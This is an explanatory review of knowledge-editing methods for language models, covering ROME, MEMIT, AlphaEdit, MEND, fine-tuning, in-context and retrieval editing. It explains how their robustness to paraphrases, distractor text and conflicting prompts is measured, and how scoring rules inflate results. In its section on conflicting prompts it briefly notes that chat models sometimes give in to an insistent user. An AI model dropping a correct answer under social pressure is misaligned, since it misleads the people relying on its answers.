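# Robustness of weight editing compared with in-context and retrieval-based editing of language models

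## What knowledge editing is and how its robustness is tested

Knowledge editing means changing a single fact in a language model's answers while leaving its other answers unchanged. Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, (s, r, o), where the object is the answer to a question about the subject and relation. An edit changes (s, r, o) to (s, r, o*) to make the model give the new answer, o*, instead of the original answer, o.

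In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) edited Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open chat model, to change its answer about who wrote the novel *Misery*. The subject of this edit is *Misery*, the relation is authorship, the original, correct answer is Stephen King and the new answer is Richard Dawkins. When the conversation moved on to Dawkins himself, the edited model correctly said that he is a biologist, then contradicted its earlier answer about the novel. A return to the original answer is called a reversion, and an edit is robust to the extent that the new answer survives such changes in the conversation.

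Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, argue for editing on the grounds that even large models lack specialised knowledge and repeat obsolete facts unless updated, and that retraining them can be prohibitively expensive. They mention search services that must keep up with the news, and companies that want a model to contain facts about their own products. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call an edit modification if it replaces an existing answer and injection if it adds a new one. Reversion is a risk mainly for modification, since an injected fact has no earlier answer for the model to return to.

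Researchers test knowledge editing with counterfactual edits, such as making a model credit Dawkins with *Misery*. If the new answer were true, the model might already have contained it, and a correct answer after the edit would prove little. Before editing, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J scored 26.4 percent on the 10,000 real-world facts that the mass-editing team was about to insert. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) therefore collected false answers that are usually less probable than the true ones before editing, although unedited GPT-J rated the false answer higher in 16.3 percent of their test cases.

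### Where each kind of editor keeps the new fact

Three families of editor store the new fact in the model's weights, the numbers that training has set. Closed-form editors (mainly ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit) compute the weight change by solving a least-squares problem. Meta-learned editors such as MEND use a second network, trained in advance, to produce the change. Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the new fact, usually in a few selected layers. In all three families, the edited model then answers questions with nothing added to the prompt.

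The other two families do not change the model's weights. In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt, so that the model reads "The author of Misery is Richard Dawkins" immediately before the question. The IKE method also adds demonstrations of how to use such a fact. Without that text in the prompt, the model answers as it did before. Retrieval-based methods such as SERAC and GRACE keep edits in an external store, which may hold text, vectors or small auxiliary models. For each question, the system looks for an edit that seems relevant, and if it finds none, the original model answers.

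Some papers categorize these methods differently. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, classify IKE as memory-based because it retrieves its demonstrations from a store. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, exclude methods that work through the prompt or a retriever from "genuine model editing". The disagreement matters in practice because a comparison limited to weight editors cannot show whether adding a line of text to the prompt would have worked better.

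### Three tests of robustness

Every edit has a scope, the set of questions whose answers it should change. The edited model should give the new answer to these questions and behave as it did before the edit on all others. For example, an edit that changes the author of Misery has "Who wrote Misery?" in its scope but not "Who wrote The Shining?", although the original answer to both is Stephen King.

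A paraphrase is the same question in other words or another format. If the edit used the sentence "The author of Misery is", a mild paraphrase would be "Who wrote Misery?". Yao and colleagues complained in 2023 that the usual paraphrases, often made by translating a sentence into another language and back, changed little more than a word or two. Ma and colleagues changed the sentences more. They had a language model expand each one and then blanked out the answer, so the gap could come at the start or in the middle, as in "Readers know ____ as the author of Misery, a novel of captivity." They also replaced the subject with a pronoun, so that the edited model had to work out from the preceding text what "it" referred to.

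A distractor is text placed before the question that neither answers it nor contradicts the new answer. For *Misery* it could be a page on the novel's plot and its film version, without any mention of Stephen King. Ma and colleagues took passages of about 300 words from Wikipedia entries on the subject and removed the original answer. In other versions they placed an unrelated entry in front, or recast the material as a dialogue of three to five turns, sometimes with a stretch of irrelevant conversation in the middle. Such text is less neutral than it looks. An account of *Misery* is full of details that appear beside King's name in ordinary writing, and may well prompt the original answer without containing it. (Readers of the wider literature should note that *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "distractor" for something else, a question about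 a neighbouring subject.)

A conflicting prompt denies or doubts the new answer, or asserts a different one. Ma and colleagues wrote two, and *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) still uses both. Each begins with the question and the new answer. In the milder one, the user then objects that this contradicts their understanding, insists that the answer is "something else", and tells the model to think again. In the *Misery* example, this prompt never mentions King, the original answer. The harsher one states the original answer, adds the concession and apology that a chatbot might offer, and then repeats the question. A reversion after the harsher prompt is weaker evidence that the original answer survived in the weights, because the model could have copied it from the prompt. Some of the yielding may also be unrelated to editing, as chat models sometimes give in to an insistent user. Ma and colleagues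 show the unedited model keeping its factual answer in the *Misery* dialogue, but a single case is a weak control.

### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of test questions to which the edited model gives the new answer. Most papers call accuracy on the exact wording of the edit "reliability" or "efficacy", and accuracy on paraphrases "generalisation" or "generality". Reversion is the share of questions to which the model gives the original answer. The two need not add up to 100 percent, because a model that stops answering "Dawkins" may name someone else, such as Agatha Christie, or decline to name anyone.

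Locality measures how well an edit leaves answers outside its scope unchanged. After the *Misery* edit, the model should still attribute *The Shining* to King and *The Selfish Gene* to Dawkins. An editor that makes the model answer "Richard Dawkins" to every question about a novel would score perfectly on accuracy, so accuracy and locality need to be read together.

Portability is a model's ability to use an edit in further inferences. Yao and colleagues introduced it with questions that refer to the subject by another name, reverse the relation, or require an extra step. For example, if an edit makes Dawkins the author of *Misery*, the model should answer that the book's author is a biologist and include the book in a list of Dawkins's works. Cohen and colleagues call such consequences ripple effects. Papers define these categories differently, which matters when reading their tables. *Towards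 Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts logically dependent questions as part of generality, whereas Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, treat portability as a separate measure. They also distinguish single editing, in which the model receives one new fact, from sequential editing, in which many edits accumulate in the same model.

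### Three ways of scoring an answer

The most lenient method counts an edit as a success if the model assigns more probability to the new answer than to the original one. Suppose that after the edit the model gives Dawkins 3 percent, King 2 percent and Agatha Christie 40 percent. The edit counts as a success, even though the model would most likely answer that Christie wrote *Misery*. This rule is still common for CounterFact, one of the two main datasets. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) uses it for CounterFact, but for zsRE, the other main dataset, it requires the new answer to be the model's most probable one. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) requires an exact match instead. It also tests edited models on negated questions, on the reasoning that a model which completes both "The author of Misery is" and "The author of Misery is not" with the same name has only learned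 to produce that name and has not learned a fact about authorship.

Teacher forcing scores the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The scorer gives the model the question and the correct answer, and checks at each position in the answer whether the model's most probable next token is correct. The model therefore never has to continue from its own mistakes, as it does in free generation, where it predicts each token from the question and the tokens it has already written.

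The difference appears, for example, when the model splits the new answer into three tokens, "Richard", "Daw" and "kins", and the edit has only partly worked.

| Position | Teacher forcing: text the model sees | Its top token | Free generation: text the model sees | Token it writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The author of Misery is | Stephen (wrong) | The author of Misery is | Stephen |
| 2 | The author of Misery is Richard | Daw (right) | The author of Misery is Stephen | King |
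| 3 | The author of Misery is Richard Daw | kins (right) | The author of Misery is Stephen King | full stop |

This edit scores 67 percent under teacher forcing, with two of three tokens correct, but zero under free generation, where the model reverts completely. The later tokens were correct largely because the scorer had supplied the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues give the example of "Massachusetts", after which "Institute of Technology" is a likely continuation whatever the question was. They also tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on zsRE questions where the model's own answer disagreed with the reference answer, and teacher forcing still marked 37.6 percent of the tokens correct.

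Requiring all three tokens to match would catch this error but miss another, because teacher forcing also fixes the length of the answer. A model that writes "Richard Dawkins, a pen name of Stephen King" gets full marks if only the first three tokens are scored. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that edited models often continued past the right answer with repetitive, irrelevant or false text. Under their stricter evaluation, average success was 38.5 percent, compared with roughly 96 percent in earlier reports. By September 2026, *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) was treating free generation as a core metric.

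When a model generates text freely, evaluators must decide what it answered. Ma and colleagues keep the first sentence, remove punctuation and capitalization, and search for the new answer. To test for reversion, they search for the original answer, ignoring whatever follows phrases such as "instead of" or "not". A string search takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but it can match a sentence denying that Richard Dawkins wrote *Misery*, because the sentence contains his name, and it fails to match "MIT" with "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Yang and colleagues instead have another language model judge the answer.

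High scores on the usual locality tests are also poor evidence that an edit left the rest of the model unchanged. Liu and colleagues found that only about a third of 2,000 zsRE locality questions had a reference answer consistent with what Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave before any edit, so the tests often compared the edited model with an answer the original model had not given. On GPT-2 XL and CounterFact, they also gradually weakened the term that protects other facts in a closed-form edit. Over the full range, the score on the usual two-answer comparison fell from 77.8 to 68.4 percent, while the overlap between the model's ten most probable next tokens before and after the edit fell from 100 to 51.9 percent.

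### CounterFact and zsRE

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact for their 2022 study of ROME. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false statement to insert, two paraphrases, and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the original answer is also true and should not change. In the *Misery* example, the neighbouring subjects would be other books by King. Meng and colleagues chose close neighbours because damage from an edit is most likely to show there, and they had found that tests on zsRE's randomly chosen, unrelated facts detected little of this damage.

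zsRE is older and began with a different purpose. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, wanted to train systems that pull facts out of text, and paid crowd workers to phrase each relation as a question in several ways. For occupation these included "What did x do for a living?" and "What is x's job?". After checking, 1,192 question templates for 120 relations remained, and because they came in groups with one meaning, later researchers had a ready supply of paraphrases. What counts as the new answer in zsRE depends on the study. The mass-editing team inserted correct facts, while Ma and colleagues, following Yao and colleagues, inserted an alternative answer, so two zsRE scores may describe rather different tasks.

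CounterFact and zsRE probably both make editing look easier than it is. Ma and colleagues found that unedited Llama-2 rated the original answer no more likely than the new one on roughly one in six CounterFact records and more than a third of zsRE records. A low reversion rate is easy to achieve on such records. The subjects are also obscure. Many have Wikipedia pages with 100 to 1,000 views a month, whereas ordinary question-answering datasets contain more subjects with 10,000 to 100,000. When Ma and colleagues sorted CounterFact by popularity, edits to better-known subjects failed more often on paraphrases.

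## ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit: editing by solving for new weights

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time. The main closed-form editors, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, all change the same feed-forward matrix in each layer they edit. They differ in how many layers they edit and in how they protect the model's other facts.

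### A feed-forward layer as a memory

The feed-forward network multiplies its input by a first matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. Researchers call W's input vector the key, k, and its output vector the value, v, so v = Wk. The layer adds v to the token's running total, which later layers take as input.

Meng and colleagues built ROME on the hypothesis that W works as an associative memory. On this view, training stores many key-value pairs in W by making WK as close as possible to V, where the columns of K and V are the keys and values. In the prompt "The author of Misery is", the key at the last token of "Misery" represents the novel. W maps this key to a value that represents facts about the novel, and attention in later layers copies the relevant part to the end of the prompt. To make the model answer "Richard Dawkins", an editor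 keeps the key and changes the value that W returns for it.

A matrix returns a value for every key, not only for exact matches as a database does, and similar keys get similar values. An edit to *Misery* can therefore work for a wording that wasn't used to make it, but it can also accidentally change the model's answers about another novel.

### ROME, step by step

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) inserts one fact into one layer. To choose the layer, Meng and colleagues measured where GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) recalls facts. They ran the model on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, so that it usually stopped giving the right answer. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the original internal state at a single token and layer. If restoring a state brings back the answer "Seattle",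 that state matters for recall.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at layer 15 on the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward networks accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6. When the team tried ROME at every layer and token, edits carried over to paraphrases best at the subject's last token, peaking at layer 18.

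For GPT-J, the default layer to edit is layer 6, which also comes from averaged tracing results. However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports differences between where tracing locates a fact and where editing works. A successful edit at a layer is therefore poor evidence that the original fact was stored there.

ROME next computes the key, k∗. The model generates 50 random openings of 2 to 10 tokens and processes the subject after each one, and ROME averages the 50 keys at the subject's last token. Averaging makes the edit less dependent on what comes before the subject, but the openings are short and random, and none of them rewords the subject.

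ROME then searches for the new value, v∗, by gradient descent on this one vector, keeping all the weights fixed. The search raises the probability of "Richard Dawkins" after the prompt, again across the random openings. It also penalises any change in what the model predicts after "Misery is a", so that the model still describes *Misery* as a novel rather than a book about biology.

Only the last step has a closed form. ROME looks for the new matrix Ŵ that fits the old pairs as well as possible while returning exactly v∗ for k∗. The solution is

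Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, with Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗).

The matrix C = KKᵀ measures how large the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text are in each direction of the key space. Multiplying by its inverse shifts the weight change towards directions in which keys from ordinary text are small. The change is "rank-one", meaning that it is a single column times a single row.

In the 2022 tests on CounterFact, single ROME edits to GPT-2 XL succeeded on 96.4 percent of paraphrases. The score on neighbouring subjects fell from 78.1 to 75.4 percent, compared with 40.4 percent after fine-tuning one layer. These figures use the lenient two-answer comparison. Edits also work in only one direction. An edit that changes the writer of *Misery* to Richard Dawkins uses a key for *Misery*, so a request to list Dawkins's books never produces the novel. Changing that answer takes a second edit.

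### How much of an edit reaches another wording

The formula also gives the effect of the edit on any other question. Multiplying Ŵ by the key k of that question gives

Ŵk = Wk + (v∗ − Wk∗) × (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗).

The term v∗ − Wk∗ is the intended shift from the old value to the new one. The shift for the question is this term multiplied by the fraction at the end, which is 1 when k = k∗.

Suppose keys have only two coordinates, C is the identity matrix, and k∗ = (1, 0). The share is then the first coordinate of k. A question with key (0.8, 0.6) gets 80 percent of the shift, and one with key (0.3, 0.95) gets 30 percent. Both keys are about as long as k∗ but point in different directions.

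Whether a partial shift is enough depends on how strongly the model favoured the original answer. Suppose it scored King 4 points above Dawkins in logits, the raw scores it turns into probabilities. Suppose also that the full shift moves this gap 6 points towards Dawkins, and that later layers pass the shift on in proportion.

| Key of the question | Share of the shift | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edit's own wording | 100% | Dawkins ahead by 2.0 |
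| (0.8, 0.6) | 80% | Dawkins ahead by 0.8 |
| (0.3, 0.95) | 30% | King ahead by 2.2 |

The last row is a reversion, which can happen because ROME never erases the old value. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Keys to Robust Edits* that W still contributes Wk, and the edit adds a correction to it. From this they derive two bounds on kᵀC⁻¹k∗, which they call whitened similarity. It must stay above a minimum for every wording of the edited subject and below a maximum for everything else. A larger v∗ would help weakly matching paraphrases, but it also lowers the maximum, because less overlap is then enough for an unrelated key to produce the new answer. Their proof assumes a single attention layer between the edited layer and the output, so the bounds are only a rough guide to real models.

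Rewording a prompt changes the key only when it changes the text before the subject, as in "Who wrote Misery?", or calls the subject by another name. A token in these models takes information only from tokens before it, so the key at "Misery" is the same in "Misery was written by" and "Misery is the work of".

How much of the shift a paraphrase gets also depends on the matrix C. Suppose that ordinary keys vary ten times less along the second axis than along the first, so that C⁻¹ multiplies the second coordinate by 10. Let k∗ be (0.8, 0.6) and the paraphrase's key be (0.96, 0.28). The paraphrase would get 94 percent of the shift if C were the identity matrix, but it gets 58 percent with this C, because the two keys differ most on the axis to which C⁻¹ gives more weight.

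### MEMIT: many facts over several layers

ROME handles one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues published later in 2022, inserts thousands together. It looks for the matrix with the smallest total squared error over the old pairs and all the new ones. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and R is the matrix of intended shifts, the change to W is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

Here C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over sampled text, multiplied by a weight λ, typically 15,000. A larger λ protects old facts more but writes new ones less firmly. Unlike ROME, MEMIT does not force the memory to return the new value exactly. For a single fact, a question with key k receives a share of the shift equal to k∗ᵀC₀⁻¹k / (1 + k∗ᵀC₀⁻¹k∗), so even the edit's own wording receives slightly less than the full shift. Relative to that wording, a paraphrase receives the same proportion of the shift as it would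 under ROME.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over a range of layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds the internal state at layer 8, on the subject's last token, that would produce the new answer. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the difference between the current state and this target, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the activations after editing each layer, because a change in one layer alters the keys in the next. Each layer has its own key for the subject, and a rewording can change all six keys.

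In 2022, Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 true facts from zsRE into GPT-J and compared MEMIT with three other weight editors.

| Method | Exact wording | Paraphrase | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before editing | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 |
| ROME | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 |

ROME and MEND left the model worse at these facts than it had been before editing. The comparison was uneven, though, because ROME made its 10,000 changes one after another, whereas MEMIT solved for all of them together. Meng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning did comparatively well because it, too, ran only once. MEMIT itself can fail when edits are made one at a time. In *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025), it scored 74.0 percent on paraphrases after 1,000 counterfactual edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100,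 but zero when the same edits were made singly.

### AlphaEdit: keeping the change away from other facts

MEMIT balances new facts against old ones. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the need for this balance by allowing changes only in directions orthogonal to the keys of preserved facts, which form what they call the null space of those keys. If K₀ holds the preserved keys, any change Δ within this null space satisfies ΔK₀ = 0, so the edited matrix W + Δ returns the same values for those keys as W.

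To find the directions, Fang and colleagues take keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and decompose K₀K₀ᵀ into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much the keys use it. They keep the directions with eigenvalues below 0.01 and build a matrix P that projects any change onto them. Exact zeros are rare in practice, so the null space is really a set of little-used directions, and the protection is approximate. The resulting change is

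Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, so that new edits disturb them less. P does not depend on the facts to be edited, and one computation of it serves for all later edits.

With the projection P, only the part of a key outside the directions used by preserved keys affects the edit. For a first edit to a single fact, a question with key k gets a share k∗ᵀPk / (1 + k∗ᵀPk∗) of the shift. In the earlier example, with k∗ = (0.8, 0.6) and a paraphrase at (0.96, 0.28), suppose that preserved keys use only the first axis. P then discards the first coordinate, and the paraphrase gets 0.28/0.6, or 47 percent, of the shift that the edit's own wording gets, compared with 58 percent in the whitened version. In principle, stricter protection of other facts can make an edit more sensitive to wording, if rewording mostly changes the part of the key that preserved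 keys use little.

After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit succeeded on 94.2 percent of paraphrases and MEMIT on 64.7 percent. Most of that gap probably comes from accumulated damage to the model, because MEMIT scored only 65.7 percent even on the exact wording of the edits. On GPT-J, which MEMIT's edits damaged less, AlphaEdit scored 96.4 percent on paraphrases and MEMIT 95.5 percent. AlphaEdit's projection did not keep neighbouring facts intact, and their score on Llama 3 fell from 89.5 to 67.9 percent.

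Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the experiment with the original code and reproduced the CounterFact paraphrase scores to within about one percentage point on all three original models. They saw performance collapse only at around 5,000 edits. However, the edited models wrote incoherent text even at 2,000 edits, and they could not establish whether the editing or a fault in the code was responsible. Scores based on comparing the probabilities of two answers can be high even when a model's text is incoherent.

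Suresh and Hariharan also tried five newer models. Qwen2.5-3B reached 88.8 percent on CounterFact paraphrases, and two small Llama 3.2 models did about as well. Gemma-2-2B reached only 48.2 percent, and on zsRE its accuracy on the exact wording dropped from 10.9 percent before editing to 0.4 percent. They suggest that an extra normalisation step caused this failure. Gemma-2 rescales the output of the feed-forward network before adding it to the running total, so later layers do not receive the value that AlphaEdit computed. Phi-3 also failed, at 50.0 percent, but this is weaker evidence about AlphaEdit. Phi-3 preferred the false answer in nearly half of the cases even before editing, which suggests that the test could not measure which facts it knew.

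### How far keys move in practice

Yan and colleagues measured the movement of keys directly, using 100 CounterFact edits on Llama 2. They changed the questions in three ways. They replaced each subject with ten other names written by GPT-4o mini, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", shuffled the subject's tokens, and put 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text in front. They computed each new key's whitened similarity to the original, scaled so that the original scores 1.0, which makes it close to the share of the shift derived above. Renaming and shuffling generally brought the similarity below 0.4, sometimes to the level of a random key. With long text in front, it ranged from 0.2 to 0.9.

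They also found that, in about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text, the keys for many subjects had very high whitened similarity to keys from unrelated passages. One of the closest matches to "Michael Jordan" was a passage that ended in "Kobe". An edit to Jordan's sport could therefore change what the model writes about Kobe Bryant, another basketball player.

The edited models behaved broadly as expected from the keys. With one edit at a time on Llama-2-7B, ROME always succeeded on the exact wording, but on only about 62 percent of renamed subjects and 13 percent of shuffled ones. Long text did much less harm, and about 90 percent of answers were still correct. That fits the idea of a threshold, since a question can lose much of the shift before the original answer overtakes the new one. MEMIT did better on all three tests, with 73 percent on renamed subjects, about 31 percent on shuffled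 ones and 93 percent with long text.

The result for shuffled names matters least of the three. "ia Sloven" does not name anything, so a model that fails to place it in Antarctica has hardly made a mistake. Yan and colleagues include shuffling mainly to show how it changes the keys.

Their repair, the Robust Edit Pathway (REP), adds a small trained network between the key and W. One part moves the keys of renamed or displaced subjects towards k∗, and a gate turns this shift on or off for each token. The table shows ROME's success rates with and without REP.

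| Change to the question | Variants used to train REP | New variants |
|---|---|---|
| Subject renamed | 61.0 → 88.0 | 62.6 → 75.5 |
| Subject's tokens shuffled | 13.0 → 59.9 | 13.7 → 28.7 |
| Long text in front | 89.8 → 91.7 | 89.8 → 91.3 |

The paper's headline gain of 66.4 points is for another editor, EMMET, on shuffled names that REP had seen in training. On new shuffles the gain was 26.0 points. For ROME, the fairest figure is probably the 12.9-point gain on new names for the subject, which came with a 1.5-point drop in locality. Yan and colleagues tested only single edits, so it is unclear how well the gate would distinguish between hundreds of edited subjects.

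### Related text before the question

Random Wikipedia text is a mild test because it rarely relates to the edited fact. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, built a benchmark called CHED from related text. For nearly every CounterFact edit, they collected entities that Wikidata, a public database of facts, links to the subject, the original answer or the new answer. From these they picked words that were rare in the collection and close in meaning to the linked item. They then had GPT-4o mini write sentences of at most 20 words using them. For example, if an edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, one sentence is about FIBA, the international basketball federation. A second set of sentences names the subject or one of the two answers.

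They count an edit as successful only if the model's output of up to 50 tokens contains the new answer and not the original one. The table gives success rates after 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct for MEMIT and for CoRE, the team's own variant of MEMIT.

| Sentence before the question | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| Names the subject | 86.4 | 89.0 |
| Names the original answer | 46.4 | 55.4 |
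| Names the new answer | 93.6 | 95.1 |
| Names something linked to the subject | 82.2 | 89.0 |
| Names something linked to the original answer | 72.7 | 83.1 |
| Names something linked to the new answer | 88.0 | 93.2 |

The drop to 46.4 percent makes the problem look worse than it is, because the model may well mention basketball again once a sentence has mentioned it, and this scoring rule counts "soccer, though he began with basketball" as a failure. The 72.7 percent result is better evidence of reversion, because the word "basketball" does not have to appear in the prompt. The linked word alone had nearly the same effect (73.2 percent).

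Park and colleagues also tested whether any added text would have the same effect. In a separate test that checked only ten tokens of output, they presented the sentences as a message from the user. MEMIT succeeded in 73.9 percent of cases after sentences linked to the original answer, 85.2 percent when a random word replaced the linked word, and 87.4 percent after unrelated sentences. Without the chat format, success after the linked sentences rose to 86.5 percent. The team speculates that chat training makes models attend more to what users write.

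Changes in the key may not explain all of this. A word such as "FIBA" can change the key at "Michael Jordan", but attention can also carry information from that word directly to the end of the prompt, where it may favour "basketball" without passing through the edited memory. Park and colleagues found that the linked words received the most attention of any word in the sentence far more often than chance would predict. Making the key more stable would not prevent this direct influence.

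CoRE changes how MEMIT finds the new value. MEMIT optimises it after openings that begin with bland words such as "The" or "Because". CoRE uses openings made from the subject, the original answer and the new answer, and penalises differences between the model's internal states across them. When the prompt followed sentences linked to the original answer, the new openings alone raised success from 72.7 to 80.1 percent, and the penalty added another 3 points. General ability stayed about the same. EMMET held up better than MEMIT or CoRE against sentences that named the original answer (78.0 percent), but it did so by ruining the model, whose average on general tests fell from 49.9 to 7.4.

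CHED does little to compare weight editors with in-context editing. The team tried IKE, an in-context method, but it succeeded in at most 1 percent of cases under their scoring, and they left it out of the main results.

SUIT changes the key itself. Park and colleagues computed keys for 10,000 subjects and found directions that many of them share, which may represent something as general as being a proper noun. SUIT removes this shared part from k∗ before editing. In an AlphaEdit update, the shared part accounted for 81 percent of the effect on questions about neighbouring subjects but 47 percent of the effect on paraphrases, so removing it should protect neighbours more than it weakens paraphrases. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, SUIT, which also restricts the new value, kept 74.2 percent of neighbouring answers, compared with 31.0 percent for AlphaEdit, and scored slightly higher on paraphrases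 (90.3 against 88.7). It also consistently outperformed the other editors on CHED. Removing the right part of the key can evidently make an editor more specific without making it more brittle.

### Several edits to one subject

Suppose someone wants to change both the author of *Misery* and its year of publication. In "Misery was written by" and "Misery was published in", the key at "Misery" is the same, but each fact needs a different value. MEMIT-Merge looks for one value that gives both new answers. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) found that such edits worked for the original statements but often failed when the user asked a question or gave an instruction.

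They measured tolerance and deviation on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Tolerance is the amount of random noise that can be added to the new value before the model starts to lose the new answers. It averaged 92.9 for single edits but 23.3 when several facts shared one value. Deviation is how far the edit's contribution moves when the same fact appears in another format. It averaged 26.1, slightly more than the tolerance for shared values.

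The keys themselves barely changed across statements, questions and instructions, with cosine similarities (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) between 0.88 and 0.92. Liu and colleagues attribute the deviation to C⁻¹, which enlarges differences along directions that ordinary text rarely uses, as in the example where 94 percent became 58. They call this the covariance trap. When they replaced C with the identity matrix, the deviation fell to 17.4, within the tolerance.

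Their measurement is more convincing than their proof. The proof assumes at one step that the change in the key has no whitened overlap with the edited keys, but by the update formula, such a change would not weaken the edit at all. The figures also suggest that the trap matters mainly when one subject is edited several times, since a deviation of 26 would be harmless to a single edit, whose tolerance is 93.

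C is meant to protect other facts, but Liu and colleagues argue that it is unnecessary because keys of different subjects are already almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in their example. Yan and colleagues found near-collisions, but they searched a large body of text for the worst cases and measured similarity after multiplying by C⁻¹, so their result does not directly contradict Liu and colleagues' argument.

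The resulting method, RoSE, uses the identity matrix and also optimises the new value over prompts in several formats. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, paraphrase success under instructions rose from 52.8 percent with MEMIT-Merge to 63.8 percent with RoSE, and locality fell by half a point. The unedited model scored 38.7 percent on the same test, so RoSE's gain over no editing was about 25 points.

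## MEND and fine-tuning: editing by gradient

ROME and its successors solve for the new weights. Gradient-based editors start with an ordinary training step: they run the model on the new fact, measure the error in its answer, and compute a change to the weights that would reduce the error. Fine-tuning applies the change and repeats the step until the model gives the new answer. MEND uses a second network to modify the change, then applies it once.

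### What one training step changes

Suppose a layer multiplies its input vector u by a matrix W. Let δ be the gradient of the loss (the model's error) at the layer's output, so that δᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes with output i. The entry of W in row i and column j connects input j to output i, so its gradient is δᵢuⱼ. For a single token, the gradient of W is therefore the outer product δuᵀ, a column times a row, like the weight change in ROME. For a longer text, the gradient is the sum of the tokens' gradients.

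A gradient step of size α changes W to W − αδuᵀ. If a token in another question has input u′, its output shifts by −αδ(uᵀu′). This is uᵀu′ / uᵀu times the shift for the edit's own wording, the same ratio as under ROME if C were the identity matrix. Without ROME's C⁻¹, the output for unrelated text shifts as much as the output for a paraphrase when their inputs are equally similar to u.

### MEND: a network that rewrites the gradient

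MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition), introduced by Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, trains a network to improve this step. The network has to be small enough to train. The gradient for a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns has 100 million entries, and even a linear network that took in all of them and produced one new column and row would need two trillion weights. Because the gradient is the outer product of δ and u, MEND's network needs only these two vectors, or 20,000 numbers. It returns altered versions, δ̃ and ũ, and the edited matrix is W − αδ̃ũᵀ. In GPT-style models, MEND edits the feed-forward matrices of the last three layers.

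Changing u changes which other questions the edit affects. Suppose the edit's input is (1, 0), a paraphrase is (0.8, 0.6) and an unrelated question is (0.8, −0.6). Under plain fine-tuning, the paraphrase and the unrelated question both get 80 percent of the shift that the edit's own input gets. If the network replaces u with ũ = (1, 1), the paraphrase gets 140 percent and the unrelated question 20 percent. The network has to learn from examples that the second coordinate separates the two.

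Each training example contains an edit, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated question. For the edit "Who wrote Misery?", with the answer "Richard Dawkins", MEND computes the gradient, alters it and applies the result to the model. Two losses then measure the effect:

L_e = −log p_edited(Richard Dawkins | "Who is the author of Misery?")

L_loc = KL(p_original ‖ p_edited), computed on the unrelated question.

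The loss L_e is small if the edited model gives the new answer to the paraphrase. The loss L_loc uses the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is small if the edit has not changed the model's answers to the unrelated question. Training adjusts the editor network to reduce 0.1 × L_e + L_loc and leaves the original model unchanged. For models of more than 10 billion parameters, training took less than a day on one GPU. Once trained, the editor needs only the new question and answer to make an edit.

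In their 2021 tests, Mitchell and colleagues averaged edit success over the exact wording of each edit and its paraphrases. On zsRE with the 2.8-billion-parameter model T5-XL, MEND scored 88 percent and fine-tuning 58 percent. With the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL, MEND scored 89 percent and fine-tuning 87 percent. MEND could also combine 25 edits in one update with 96 percent success.

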